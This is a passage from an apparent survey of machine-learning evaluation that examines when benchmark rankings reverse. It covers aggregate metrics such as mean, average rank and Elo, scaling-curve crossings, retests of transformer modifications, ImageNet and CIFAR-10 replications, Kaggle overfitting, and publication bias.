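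BARO's lead is the only one that exceeds its spread and the only one that holds on every system. In the main analysis, Hu and colleagues found the same pattern across 23 pairs of published methods. Of the 15 leads that exceeded their spread, 14 held on every system, while 6 of the other 8 reversed on at least one.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because no value in a set of *k* numbers can be further from the average than (*k* − 1)/√*k* times the spread. With three systems, a pooled lead of more than about 1.15 times the spread therefore cannot reverse on any of them, and with four systems the limit is 1.5 times. The spread is a useful summary of the tested systems because leaderboards usually omit it, but it is less useful for predicting results on a new one. When Hu and colleagues held out one system at a time and ranked the methods on the rest, the higher-ranked of two neighboring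 methods did worse on the held-out system in 4 of 19 cases where the lead exceeded the spread, and in 4 of 17 where it didn't.

The result for a single system can also be wrong. In 50 of the 125 data files for one application, a column name appeared twice, which made CIRCA fail on nearly all of those files and return the candidates in input column order. CausalRCA then appeared to beat CIRCA on that application by 18.4 points. After Hu and colleagues removed the extra column, CIRCA's accuracy rose from 43.2 to 67.2 percent, and it led by 5.6 points.

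Even new data from the same application can change the order. On Sock Shop, a shopping site, BARO's accuracy fell from 84.8 percent on the first release of the data to 6.7 percent on the second. The second release also records disk activity, and BARO ranked the database's disk activity first in 81 of 90 cases, whatever the actual fault. The right answer was among its top three candidates 95.6 percent of the time, so it failed mainly at choosing which to put first. Of the 18 comparisons in both releases, 6 reversed, and 5 of those involved BARO.

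### Mean score, average rank and Elo

People choosing a model can reasonably object that they need some summary, because they can't study dozens of results for every candidate. The root-cause audit gives them some support. When Hu and colleagues picked the published method with the best average on the other systems, it was also the best published method on 8 of the 11 held-out systems and at most 12.5 points behind on the remaining three.

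This worked less well when the researchers added simple rules and the benchmarks' own baselines as candidates. The chosen method was then the best on only 2 of the 11 systems and trailed the best method by up to 37.5 points. A summary can be useful, but the right one depends on what the user needs.

#### Mean score

Averaging scores assumes that a point gained on one dataset makes up for a point lost on another, and that the datasets appear in the right proportions. This is reasonable when equal errors do equal harm on every dataset. An electricity company that loses money in proportion to its forecast error in five equally large regions should prefer A in the earlier example, because B would save it less in four regions than it would lose in the fifth. If the regions differ in size, the company should weight them by size.

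The mean is harder to defend when the scales differ for no practical reason, as with the benzene and brain recordings. Dividing each error by that of a simple baseline makes the scales more comparable, but the result then depends on the baseline, and a failed run like TimeMixer's still affects the mean.

#### Average rank

Average rank uses only the order of the models on each dataset. Its weakness is that a lead of 0.001 counts as much as a lead of 1. It suits a broad collection of datasets whose scores have no common scale, if the user cares about how often a model does well and not about how badly it sometimes fails.

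A model's average rank also depends on which other models are in the comparison. iPatch, a sixth model built for the preprint, combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. Before it was added, iTransformer tied for first place with an average rank of 2.93. Afterwards, iTransformer's average rank was 3.71, even though none of the original five models' errors had changed, because iPatch beat it on 11 of the 14 datasets. That left it tied for last with DLinear, which had been last of the original five.

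iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, but iTransformer still had the lower mean error, 0.570 compared with 0.604. The two are a real counterpart to B and A. MotorImagery accounts for most of iTransformer's advantage on the mean, and a statistical test found no evidence that the six average ranks differed by more than chance.

#### Elo

On the Elo scale that TabArena uses, a 400-point lead means expected odds of 10 to 1. B beat A on four of the five datasets, so its odds are 4 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(4), or about 241 points. Elo, like average rank, ignores the size of a win, so B's lead would be the same whether its error on the fifth dataset was 0.51 or 80.

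Elo also assumes that each model has one general level of strength, so it works poorly for models that are strong only on some tasks. A model that always wins on short forecasts and always loses on long ones gets a middling rating, which doesn't describe its performance on either.

When every model has a result on every dataset, with no ties, fitting Elo ratings to all the results at once gives the same order as average rank, because both orders depend only on each model's total number of wins against the others. Elo rankings therefore also depend on which models take part. Elo's advantages are that a gap in ratings translates into an expected win rate, and that it can handle missing results if the existing matches connect all the models. It is a sensible choice for a benchmark like TabArena, which combines classification and regression datasets whose errors have no common unit.

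A user with a specific task should give most weight to the datasets that resemble it. On the brain recordings in MotorImagery, iTransformer's error was less than half that of any of the other four original models. Someone forecasting similar recordings therefore has good reason to try it first, even though it barely leads on average across the other 13 datasets.

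## Model size and the outcome measured

Researchers usually compare architectures for language models at a tiny fraction of the size they care about, because large training runs are expensive. Training a model takes roughly 6*NT* arithmetic operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *T* is the number of tokens, the units of text the network reads. The *ArchSpace* protocol of Wang and colleagues uses five compute budgets, ranging from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, put a modern pretraining run at 10²⁵ operations, 100,000 times the largest of those budgets.

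The usual measure is validation loss, the logarithm of perplexity on text the network hasn't seen. Small models often perform too poorly on tasks for their scores to distinguish them. After training on 150 billion tokens, one of the billion-weight baselines in *ArchSpace* scored 3.2 percent on mathematics and 27.0 percent on multiple-choice science questions, close to what guessing would get. Loss is calculated from every token in the validation text, so it can reveal much smaller differences.

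Researchers who apply a ranking of smaller models by loss to the large models in use have to assume that the order stays the same as models grow and that models with lower loss also perform better on tasks. If either assumption fails, the ranking can flip.

When a claim is about large models, testing at a larger size and on real tasks tightens the protocol because it replaces extrapolation with measurement. For someone who needs a small model, the results at small size are the relevant ones, even if the order reverses at larger sizes.

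### How scaling curves cross

Researchers often describe how loss falls with compute by fitting the curve

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*(*C*/*C*₀)^(−γ)

Here *C* is the compute, *C*₀ is a reference budget, and *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. *A* is the amount by which the loss exceeds *E* at the reference budget, and γ sets how quickly the loss approaches *E* as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, *L* − *E* plotted against *C* is a straight line with slope −γ.

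If two architectures share *E* and γ, their lines are parallel and never cross. With γ at 0.10, an architecture whose *A* is 10 percent higher needs 2.6 times as much compute to reach the same loss, at every scale. If γ differs, the lines cross at

*C* = *C*₀ (*A*_Q/*A*_P)^(1/(γ_Q − γ_P))

Suppose P has an *A* of 1.00 and a γ of 0.10, while Q has an *A* of 1.10 and a γ of 0.12. Both have a floor of 1.80, and *C*₀ is 10¹⁸.

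| Compute | Loss of P | Loss of Q | P's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | **2.800** | 2.900 | 0.100 |
| 10¹⁹ | **2.594** | 2.634 | 0.040 |
| 10²⁰ | **2.431** | 2.433 | 0.002 |
| 10²¹ | 2.301 | **2.280** | −0.021 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.000 | **1.959** | −0.041 |

A team that stopped at 10²⁰ would see P win at every budget, and only P's shrinking lead would suggest that the ranking might flip. The crossing is also hard to predict because it depends strongly on the difference between the two values of γ. These lines cross at about 1.2 × 10²⁰, but if the difference were 0.01 instead of 0.02, they would cross at 1.4 × 10²², a budget more than a hundred times larger.

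According to Chen and colleagues, the conventional view is that changes to an architecture affect *A* but not γ, in which case small-scale rankings would mostly hold at larger scales. They found exceptions, including a transformer with a step added to rescale the network's internal state between blocks of layers and add back the output of an earlier block. To match its loss, a standard transformer needed 1.12 times as much compute at 10¹⁸ operations and 1.25 times as much at 10²⁰. The ranking did not flip, because the modified network was ahead throughout and its lead grew.

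This advantage in slope disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained the modified network with the standard transformer's settings. A fitted slope therefore depends on tuning, just as a single score does.

### The Evolved Transformer falls behind

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) pretrained more than 100 models from about a dozen designs with the same recipe. One design, the Evolved Transformer, came from an automated architecture search. The table compares it with the standard Transformer on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, after further training on such tasks.

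| Size | Weights: standard, Evolved | Standard | Evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 16M, 19M | 56.9 | **57.1** |
| Small | 60M, 79M | 65.3 | **66.2** |
| Base | 223M, 218M | **74.0** | 70.5 |
| Large | 738M, 1.0B | **78.3** | 77.1 |
| XL | 2.9B, 2.2B | **81.5** | 78.3 |

The Evolved Transformer's early leads are small enough to be due to chance, and at the small size it also had a third more weights. Its later deficit is more convincing because it trailed by 3.5 points at the base size, where the two networks had nearly the same number of weights, and still trailed at the large size, where it had more.

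How model size affects the ranking depends on the outcome measured. The Evolved Transformer led on pretraining loss only at the tiny size, and it did not lead at any size on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each design's results. Loss improved fastest with compute for the standard Transformer, with a slope of 0.54, against 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for Performer, which approximates attention to save computing. They concluded that the standard design scaled best even though it wasn't always the best at a given size. They fitted each line to only a few model sizes and didn't tune the training settings separately for each design, so some slopes might be steeper with better settings.

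### Testing modifications under one recipe

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang et al. (2021) rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Their baseline had 223 million weights, and they kept the hyperparameters fixed for nearly every variant. Most of the changes brought no meaningful gain. Most of those that helped were minor (such as a different activation function), added weights or running time, or came from people who had worked in the same codebase.

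Fixed hyperparameters might have held some designs back. To check, Fedus and colleagues tried 25 configurations of one of the losing designs, the Universal Transformer. Its loss fell from 2.40 to 2.265 but stayed above the baseline's 2.182.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with newer modifications and larger models. They trained a baseline and 19 modified configurations, each with 1.2 billion weights, on the same 23 billion tokens with the same optimizer and learning rate. Compute per step differed from the baseline's by at most 0.13 percent. They ranked the configurations by average accuracy on 12 tasks, including science questions, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning.

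To estimate the noise floor, they trained the baseline with three seeds. It scored 48.20, 48.15 and 48.53 percent, a mean of 48.29 with a standard deviation of 0.21 points. Seven modifications were within two standard deviations of that mean, six were further above it and six further below.

Some of these differences could be false alarms. With 19 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, at least one useless modification would look significant 62 percent of the time. Zhao and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. Five of the six losses remained significant, but only two of the six gains did:

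- Softpick, at 49.22 percent, subtracts a small constant from each attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so the network ignores positions that would get less than an equal share of attention.
- HybridNorm, at 48.96 percent, moves one of the steps that keep the network's internal values in a steady range. In the feed-forward half of each layer, it comes after the computation instead of before.

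### The same modifications at 3 billion weights

Zhao and colleagues then trained the baseline and 12 of the modifications with 3 billion weights. All three HybridNorm runs, each with a different seed, failed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 of a planned 44,000, when their values stopped being valid numbers. Zhao and colleagues blame the moved normalization step. Earlier theory links this change to internal values that grow with depth, and the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24. They didn't measure this growth, and the gradients they logged looked almost as steady as the baseline's until shortly before the runs failed. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly the timing and the theory.

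Two other modifications, which had already done badly at 1.2 billion weights, also failed. The seven remaining modifications that had scored above the baseline at the smaller size did so again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their ranking changed a great deal.

| Configuration | 1.2B weights | Rank | 3B weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | 49.22 | 1 | 50.84 | 6 |
| QK-Norm | 48.82 | 2 | 51.29 | 2 |
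| Sandwich Norm | 48.80 | 3 | 50.88 | 5 |
| ReLU² | 48.78 | 4 | 50.83 | 7 |
| Selective Attention | 48.74 | 5 | 50.97 | 4 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU | 48.63 | 6 | 51.58 | 1 |
| Selective Attention with QK-Norm | 48.52 | 7 | 51.08 | 3 |
| Baseline | 48.29 | | 49.89 | |

Of the 21 pairs among the seven modifications, 14 reversed order. Zhao and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of −0.27 between the two orders, on the same scale from 1 to −1 as Kendall's tau, but calculating it from the scores in their table gives −0.43. With only seven modifications, neither value is distinguishable from zero.

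The change in ranking is weak evidence that scaling curves cross. Six of the seven modifications were within 0.3 points of each other at the smaller size, so much of their original order was probably due to chance.

Zhao and colleagues measured all seven gains at 3 billion weights against a single baseline run, so the gains aren't independent confirmations either. If that run scored too low by chance, all seven gains are too large. However, assuming the noise is about the same as at 1.2 billion weights, the run would have to be more than four standard deviations too low to erase the smallest gain. The modifications probably do help at the larger size, though it isn't clear which helps most.

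### A noise floor from three runs

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very rough. If scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times it. The Bonferroni results treat the estimate as exact. A test that allows for this uncertainty would require a single run to be about five standard deviations from the baseline mean, even before any correction for 19 tests. Softpick's original run was 4.5 standard deviations away and HybridNorm's was 3.2, so neither would pass.

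Zhao and colleagues trained Softpick with two more seeds, which scored 49.05 and 49.31 percent, so the first score wasn't just luck. Comparing the three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, or 0.10 when corrected by multiplying by 19. They also ran QK-Norm with three seeds. If scores vary equally between seeds for all three designs, pooling the runs gives a better estimate of that variation, and the corrected p-values become about 0.01 for Softpick and 0.24 for HybridNorm. Softpick's gain is therefore probably real, but HybridNorm's was doubtful even before it failed at the larger size.

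The noise floor may also be too low. Zhao and colleagues say in one place that each seed changed the order of the training data and in another that the order stayed fixed. If it stayed fixed, the noise floor leaves out the variation caused by data order, which Bouthillier and colleagues found to be about as large as the variation caused by the starting weights.

All the modifications shared one training recipe and none was tuned separately, so the failures are less conclusive than the gains. The 3-billion-weight models also used the same peak learning rate as the smaller ones. Chen and colleagues found that larger models needed lower learning rates, so HybridNorm might have done better with a lower one. The experiment shows that HybridNorm can't simply replace the standard design at that size, but not that its gain would disappear with suitable settings.

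### Similar loss, very different task scores

The assumption that lower loss means better task performance failed badly for one modification, sigmoid attention. The table compares sigmoid attention with two other poor performers, all at 1.2 billion weights.

| Configuration | Validation loss | Above baseline | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | | 48.3 |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 | 2.4% | 32.2 |
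| SSMax | 2.563 | 3.0% | 42.1 |
| AttnRes | 2.817 | 13.2% | 42.2 |

The three modified networks rank in opposite orders by loss and by task score, although SSMax and AttnRes practically tie on tasks. Sigmoid attention has the lowest loss of the three but by far the worst task average, 16 points below the baseline.

An attention layer gives each earlier position in the text a score *z* and turns the scores into weights, which determine how much each position contributes. The standard method, softmax, makes the weights compete for a total of 1:

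weight of position *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ)

If one score is much higher than the rest, that position gets nearly all the weight. The sigmoid version that Zhao and colleagues tested treats each position separately:

weight of position *i* = sigmoid(*z*ᵢ + *b*) / *n*

Here *b* is a learned number and *n* is the length of the text, 1,024 tokens in this experiment. A sigmoid is below 1, so no position can get a weight above 1/1,024, or about 0.1 percent. The network can still combine many positions, but it can't copy strongly from a single one unless other parts of the network learn to amplify the signal enormously. This limit comes from dividing by *n*, so the result may not apply to other versions of sigmoid attention. Softpick also differs from softmax, but it can still give one position almost all the weight.

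In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage. That word often appears much earlier in the passage, so copying from one position matters. The baseline got 42 percent right, and sigmoid attention got almost none right.

Such a failure can have little effect on average loss, because most tokens are easy to predict from nearby words. Suppose one token in fifty depends on a distant lookup, and the network's probability for the right token in those cases falls from 50 percent to 2.7 percent. The average loss rises by ln(50/2.7)/50, or about 0.058, which is the whole difference between sigmoid attention and the baseline.

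LAMBADA accounts for only part of the 16 points, however, because a drop of 42 points on one task lowers a 12-task average by 3.5. Zhao and colleagues describe losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the other tasks, but those tasks would have to lose nearly 14 points each to produce the reported average. Either the description or the average is wrong, or the damage is much broader than a failure to look up single words.

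They also describe the mismatch as several times larger than the one Tay and colleagues had found, and as specific to changes in the output of attention. Earlier results suggest otherwise on both points. In Tay and colleagues' experiments, three networks reached the same loss of 1.61, but on SuperGLUE the large standard Transformer scored 78.3, the XL Funnel Transformer 68.0 and the XL MLP-Mixer 58.9. Fedus and colleagues tested transparent attention, which despite its name adds weighted connections between layers. Its loss was 2.0 percent above the baseline's, and its SuperGLUE score was 17 points lower.

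Loss was still a useful guide to task performance across all the variants that Fedus and colleagues tested. Its Spearman correlation with performance was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summarizing news articles and 0.69 for answering questions from memory. Such correlations can come mostly from the wide gap between good and poor designs.

Loss is less useful for choosing between close competitors. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on different hardware, its loss changed by 0.015, while its task average moved by only 0.01 points. Softpick's loss was 0.008 below the baseline's and QK-Norm's was 0.012 below. Both differences are smaller than the change from retraining, so loss alone would not have distinguished either from the baseline.

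### How often small experiments pick the winner

The largest study of this question varies the training data rather than the architecture. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained 1,050 models of one general design on 25 collections of text, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights. They checked how often the better of two collections at a small size was also better at the largest size, judged by average accuracy on ten tasks. At 150 million weights, this held for about 80 percent of pairs, equivalent to a Kendall's tau of about 0.6.

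None of the eight curve-fitting methods that Magnusson and colleagues tried beat a single-size comparison with the same compute. In principle they should have, since a curve fitted to several sizes can predict a crossing and a single size can't. The trends in the data often crossed, but real crossings were hard to tell from noise. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) contains a clearer case. A model with 35 million weights did better after 36 passes through a set of Wikipedia-derived text than after 24, but with 80 million weights, the loss was 0.139 lower after 24 passes.

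The outcome measured also affected how well small models predicted the winner. On two programming tasks, small models almost never produced a correct answer, so their accuracy was useless for choosing data. Magnusson and colleagues instead measured the probability that the small models assigned to the correct answer, which identified the better collection about 80 percent of the time.

The results table from Tay and colleagues allows a rough count of how often pairs of architectures keep their order as size increases, though there is no reason to expect the same 80 percent. It gives SuperGLUE scores for 12 designs at a small and a large size, nominally 60 and 738 million weights. Of the 66 pairs, 54 (82 percent) kept their order. Among the five designs that did best at the small size, 7 of the 10 pairs reversed.

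Zhao and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Ten configurations finished training at both sizes, giving 45 pairs to compare. The order held in 31 pairs and reversed in 14, and all the reversals were among the seven improvers. In both studies, small experiments were useful for rejecting poor designs but unreliable for ranking the leading ones.

Chance explains some of these reversals, because the leading designs had similar scores. At least one score from Tay and colleagues also looks like the result of a failed run. A transformer with gated layers scored 74.5 on SuperGLUE at the base size, 74.3 at the large size and 82.9 at the XL size. Its low score at the large size produced three of the seven reversals among the leaders.

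## Rankings that survive stricter tests

Hardt's view that model rankings carry over to new data better than scores do rests mostly on image classification, where researchers have repeated old comparisons on new images. Accuracy fell in most of these tests, often by more than 10 points, but the rankings hardly changed.

### New test images for ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for about a decade. Keeping the designs that score best on one test set risks fitting them to those images, and this risk was greatest for the newest models. To check for this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets and ran existing models on them in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

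Recht and colleagues copied the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers labeled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, at about the same time as the old ones. At least ten paid online workers judged whether each photograph showed its class. The researchers then picked 10,000 photographs that the workers had accepted about as often as the old images.

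Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. A straight line predicts most of the new scores well:

new CIFAR-10 accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

new ImageNet accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If two models lie on a line with slope *m*, a gap of *g* on the old test becomes *mg* on the new one, so the differential drop is (1 − *m*)*g*. The slopes for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are both above 1, so this drop is negative, meaning the leader loses less than its rival. A 3-point lead grows to about 3.3 points on ImageNet and 5.1 on CIFAR-10. If the newer models' leads had depended on the old test images, the gaps should have shrunk.

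Individual models lie slightly off the line, which is enough to reverse a narrow lead. PNASNet ranked first on the old ImageNet images with 82.9 percent, and NASNet-A ranked fourth with 82.5. Both scored 72.2 on the new images, where NASNet-A ranked first and PNASNet third. Further down, ResNet-152 (21st), DenseNet-161 (30th) and AlexNet (64th) had the same rank on both lists.

Scores depended heavily on which photographs the researchers picked. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the main new set than on the old images, but 2.1 points higher on the photographs that workers had accepted most often. That 14-point difference is about as large as the whole range among the convolutional networks after AlexNet. Old and new accuracy were still linearly related in both cases.

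### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each test set into a public part, whose scores contestants see throughout, and a private part that decides the winner. The split is usually random, so a model that does much better on the public part than on the private part has probably adapted to the public part.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In 33 of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the two scores were nearly equal across the range. The exception had a split that wasn't properly random. Four others had large average differences, but one of these drew its test data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of at most 209 examples.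 The differences were somewhat more noticeable among the top tenth of submissions, at about 1 point in two of the four largest competitions.

Roelofs and colleagues didn't study changes in rank, because entries with nearly equal scores swap places by chance. Their result therefore supports stable rankings only indirectly. If no score moves by more than 1 point, a lead of more than 2 points can't be reversed, but the top entries can be much closer than that.

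*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which the team that led the public ranking fell to eighth place on the private data. That team had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. Resampling the test data showed, however, that the eventual winner's first place was secure. Second and third place could have swapped, but both were well clear of fourth.

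### Retraining on a deliberately different dataset

In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether ImageNet led researchers to architectures that suit only ImageNet, something new test images can't show. They built a dataset of the same size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 images per class, but made it as different from ImageNet as they could. The two datasets share no classes. A program chose the new images from the web by comparing their captions with dictionary definitions, and nobody checked the labels. A network trained to tell the two datasets apart was right 97 percent of the time.

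Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine architectures from scratch on ImageNot, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022). The best accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 85 percent on ImageNet, but the nine ranked in exactly the same order. Their relative improvements over AlexNet were also nearly the same on the two datasets, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99. A December 2025 revision, *ImageNot* (2025), reports the same conclusion.

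Researchers who already know the expected ranking might keep tuning until they get it. Salaudeen and Hardt guarded against this by setting the same tuning budget for every architecture in advance and widening the search only if a model failed to train.

However, the ImageNot experiments started from the recipe that each architecture had used on ImageNet. ResNet-152's recipe called for 90 passes through the data with a simple schedule, while ConvNeXt's called for 600 passes and several modern ways of altering the training images. The result therefore applies to architectures combined with their usual recipes. A newer recipe alone raised ResNet-152's ImageNet accuracy by several points, and nobody knows whether it would keep its place on ImageNot if every network had such a recipe.

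The perfect agreement may also be partly due to luck, because some of the nine were nearly tied on ImageNet. When the researchers blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet V2, the original leader, on both datasets.

### Why the order held

Two models swap ranks under a stricter test only if the higher-ranked model's score falls further than the other's, by more than the original gap between them. In the image studies, models with similar original scores lost similar amounts, many of the gaps were large, and the models tended to fail on the same images.

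#### A test that is harder for everyone

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of the first effect. Each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill *s*, and the model classifies the image correctly with probability Φ(*s* − τ). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the model's accuracy is

Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

The score always rises with *s*. A new test set that changes only μ and σ can therefore lower every score, but it can't change which of two architectures ranks higher.

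If σ stays the same, the argument of Φ falls by the same amount for every model. Lowering it by 0.45 reproduces, to within half a point, the new CIFAR-10 scores of all seven models that Recht and colleagues list in their summary.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop | New accuracy from one shared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet | 98.4 | 95.5 | 2.9 | 95.5 |
| Shake-Shake | 97.1 | 93.0 | 4.1 | 92.6 |
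| Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 6.2 | 90.1 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 8.3 | 85.6 |
| VGG | 93.0 | 84.9 | 8.1 | 84.8 |
| Cuda-convnet | 88.5 | 77.5 | 11.0 | 77.3 |
| Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 12.5 | 73.0 |

A single increase in difficulty would produce all of these drops, even though they range from 2.9 to 12.5 points. The curve Φ is flat near 100 percent, so the same increase lowers the accuracy of the best models less. Recht and colleagues present their model as an illustration, not as the true explanation, but it fits these figures very well.

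*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) derives a similar pattern for simple classifiers, assuming that the change in the data is unrelated to what the classifier has learned. New photographs of the same classes plausibly satisfy that assumption, but removing a leak doesn't, because it takes away information that some models had learned to use.

The gene-network audit fits this explanation. *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking* separates each change in a lead into two parts, one from the share of true answers among the candidates and the other from how well each method distinguishes true answers from false ones. In every reversal, only the second part worked against the original leader.

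#### Large gaps

The nine architectures in the ImageNot study range from 57 to 85 percent accuracy on ImageNet, with an average gap of 3.5 points between neighbors. Recht and colleagues' ImageNet models range from 21 to 83 percent. A close fit over such a wide range is weak evidence of how models half a point apart, like those competing for first place, would rank under a stricter test.

*Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels for the ImageNet images and compared models' accuracy on the old and new labels. The two accuracies tracked each other closely among the weaker half of the models, but less closely among the stronger half.

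#### Models that fail on the same images

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models image by image. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85 percent of the images. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been 62 percent. All 66 models were right on the same 28 percent of the images and wrong on another 5 percent.

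The measured accuracy gap between two models is less noisy when they make errors on the same images. For two closely matched models tested on 10,000 images, the standard error of the gap is about 0.39 percentage points if they agree on 85 percent of the images and 0.62 if they agree on 62 percent.

They also protect a lead when the mix of images changes. Suppose A alone is right on a share *b* of the items and B alone on a share *c*, so that the gap is *b* − *c*. If a new test set multiplies these shares by *u* and *v*, B leads when *vc* > *ub*, or

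*v*/*u* > *b*/*c*

The table applies this to a hypothetical A with 80 percent accuracy and B with 77.

| Items on which A and B agree | A alone right | B alone right | Relative increase in B's items needed for a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% (independent errors) | 18.4% | 15.4% | more than 1.2 times |
| 85% | 9% | 6% | more than 1.5 times |
| 95% | 4% | 1% | more than 4 times |

The gap is 3 points in every row, but A's lead is much safer when B rarely succeeds where A fails. *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020) proves a related result: if models agree more than their accuracies imply, their scores on two kinds of data must follow a line unless the data differ greatly.

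Similar predictions also limit how much two models can differ in accuracy. Mania and colleagues found that designs from an automated architecture search agreed on about 97.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images, so the accuracies of a typical pair can differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. Comparing such models involves little noise, but the gaps are also very small. Architectures of different kinds, such as decision trees and neural networks, may share fewer errors, so similarity would protect their rankings less.

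### What stays put when other things flip

Studies known for ranking reversals also contain stable results. The graph networks that Shchur and colleagues tested changed rank among themselves, but as a group they stayed ahead of baselines that ignored the graph. The gap between the two groups was larger than most gaps within them.

In the temporal-graph audit, the blend of past labels and events kept first place because Wang and colleagues fitted its weights separately under each protocol. When they withheld early labels on the music dataset, the total weight on past labels fell from 0.53 to 0.32, and the blend relied more on events, which had never leaked. This blend lost 2.2 percent of its score, while the blend that used only labels lost 4.0 percent. The first blend's lead over the next method still shrank from 0.010 to 0.003. The comparison may favor it slightly, because it is Wang and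 colleagues' own method and they didn't retune NAVIS, its main competitor.

### Which kinds of tightening these studies tested

Recht and colleagues and Roelofs and colleagues thoroughly tested one kind of tightening, replacing test items that people had already used to choose models. Neither study retrained the competing models under common conditions, so the scores still reflected unequal tuning, weak training recipes and lucky seeds. A leak that affected both parts of a Kaggle test set would have raised both the public and private scores.

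ImageNot adds retraining, equal tuning budgets and very different data, but it covers only nine architectures, and their starting recipes were unequal. *Train-before-Test* also equalized preparation and found better agreement between benchmarks, though it compared whole language models rather than architectures alone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) concludes that ImageNet rankings are largely consistent whether a model gets one guess or five, or can match any of several valid labels. All three metrics give credit for naming what is in the picture, whereas point adjustment and sampled rankings changed the basis for credit much more.

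The stability studies show that new data alone seldom reorders image classifiers with clearly different scores. This finding is consistent with the reversals caused by leaks or tuning.

### How often rankings flip overall

Nobody knows what share of published rankings would reverse under a stricter protocol. Case studies can't provide a reliable estimate, because researchers tend to audit benchmarks they already suspect, and a retest that changes the winner makes a more interesting paper than one that confirms it.

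Suppose that a share *p* of all retests produce a flip, and that researchers publish flips with probability *a* and confirmations with probability *b*. The share of flips among published retests is then

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If 10 percent of retests produce a flip, and researchers publish 80 percent of flips but only 20 percent of confirmations, 31 percent of the published retests will report a flip.

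These publication rates are hypothetical, but selection of this kind can be strong. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology where 96 percent of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44 percent of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. It also cites a review of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these, 93 percent claimed to beat standard methods, and 79 percent of those claims relied on weak baselines. Unlike selection among retests, selection among original papers fills the literature with inflated leads, which makes real flips more common.

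Confirmations get published when they are surprising, as the ImageNet retest was, but a routine retest that finds the expected winner on a little-known benchmark may go unpublished.

#### Recent attempts to count

Several studies from 2026 count reversals within one field, but they count different things. The gene-network audit reports an overall reversal rate of 16.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 11.0 to 23.4 percent. That is the interval 135 independent pairs would give, but the pairs share methods, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

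*RankShift* (2026) tested 16 models that convert page images into text. When closely related scoring methods were compared page by page, the reversal rate was about 16.7 percent, which the paper treats as normal noise. Switching to a less similar method moved one model eleven places.

The number of ranking reversals depends greatly on whether near-ties are included. *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing* (2026) ranked 16 image-text matching models by three measures of how well their performance held up under a harder test. Between any two measures, 20 to 39 of the 120 pairs of models (17 to 33 percent) switched order. Only 1 to 4 of those pairs had gaps distinguishable from noise on both measures.

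The broadest survey, Oh's *Position* (2026), examined more than 1,000 pairs of leading models on ten public leaderboards. Oh called a lead fragile if it was small compared with its variation across tasks, if the leader won on no more than 60 percent of the tasks, or if removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer could reverse it. Between 39 and 75 percent of leads were fragile, depending on the leaderboard. Oh kept the scores fixed and looked for the tasks whose removal would hurt a lead most, so these figures don't measure how often rankings flip under a stricter protocol. Such a protocol might leave many fragile leads in place, and it might reverse a lead that passed all three checks if the leader had benefited from a leak.

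#### A study that could estimate the rate

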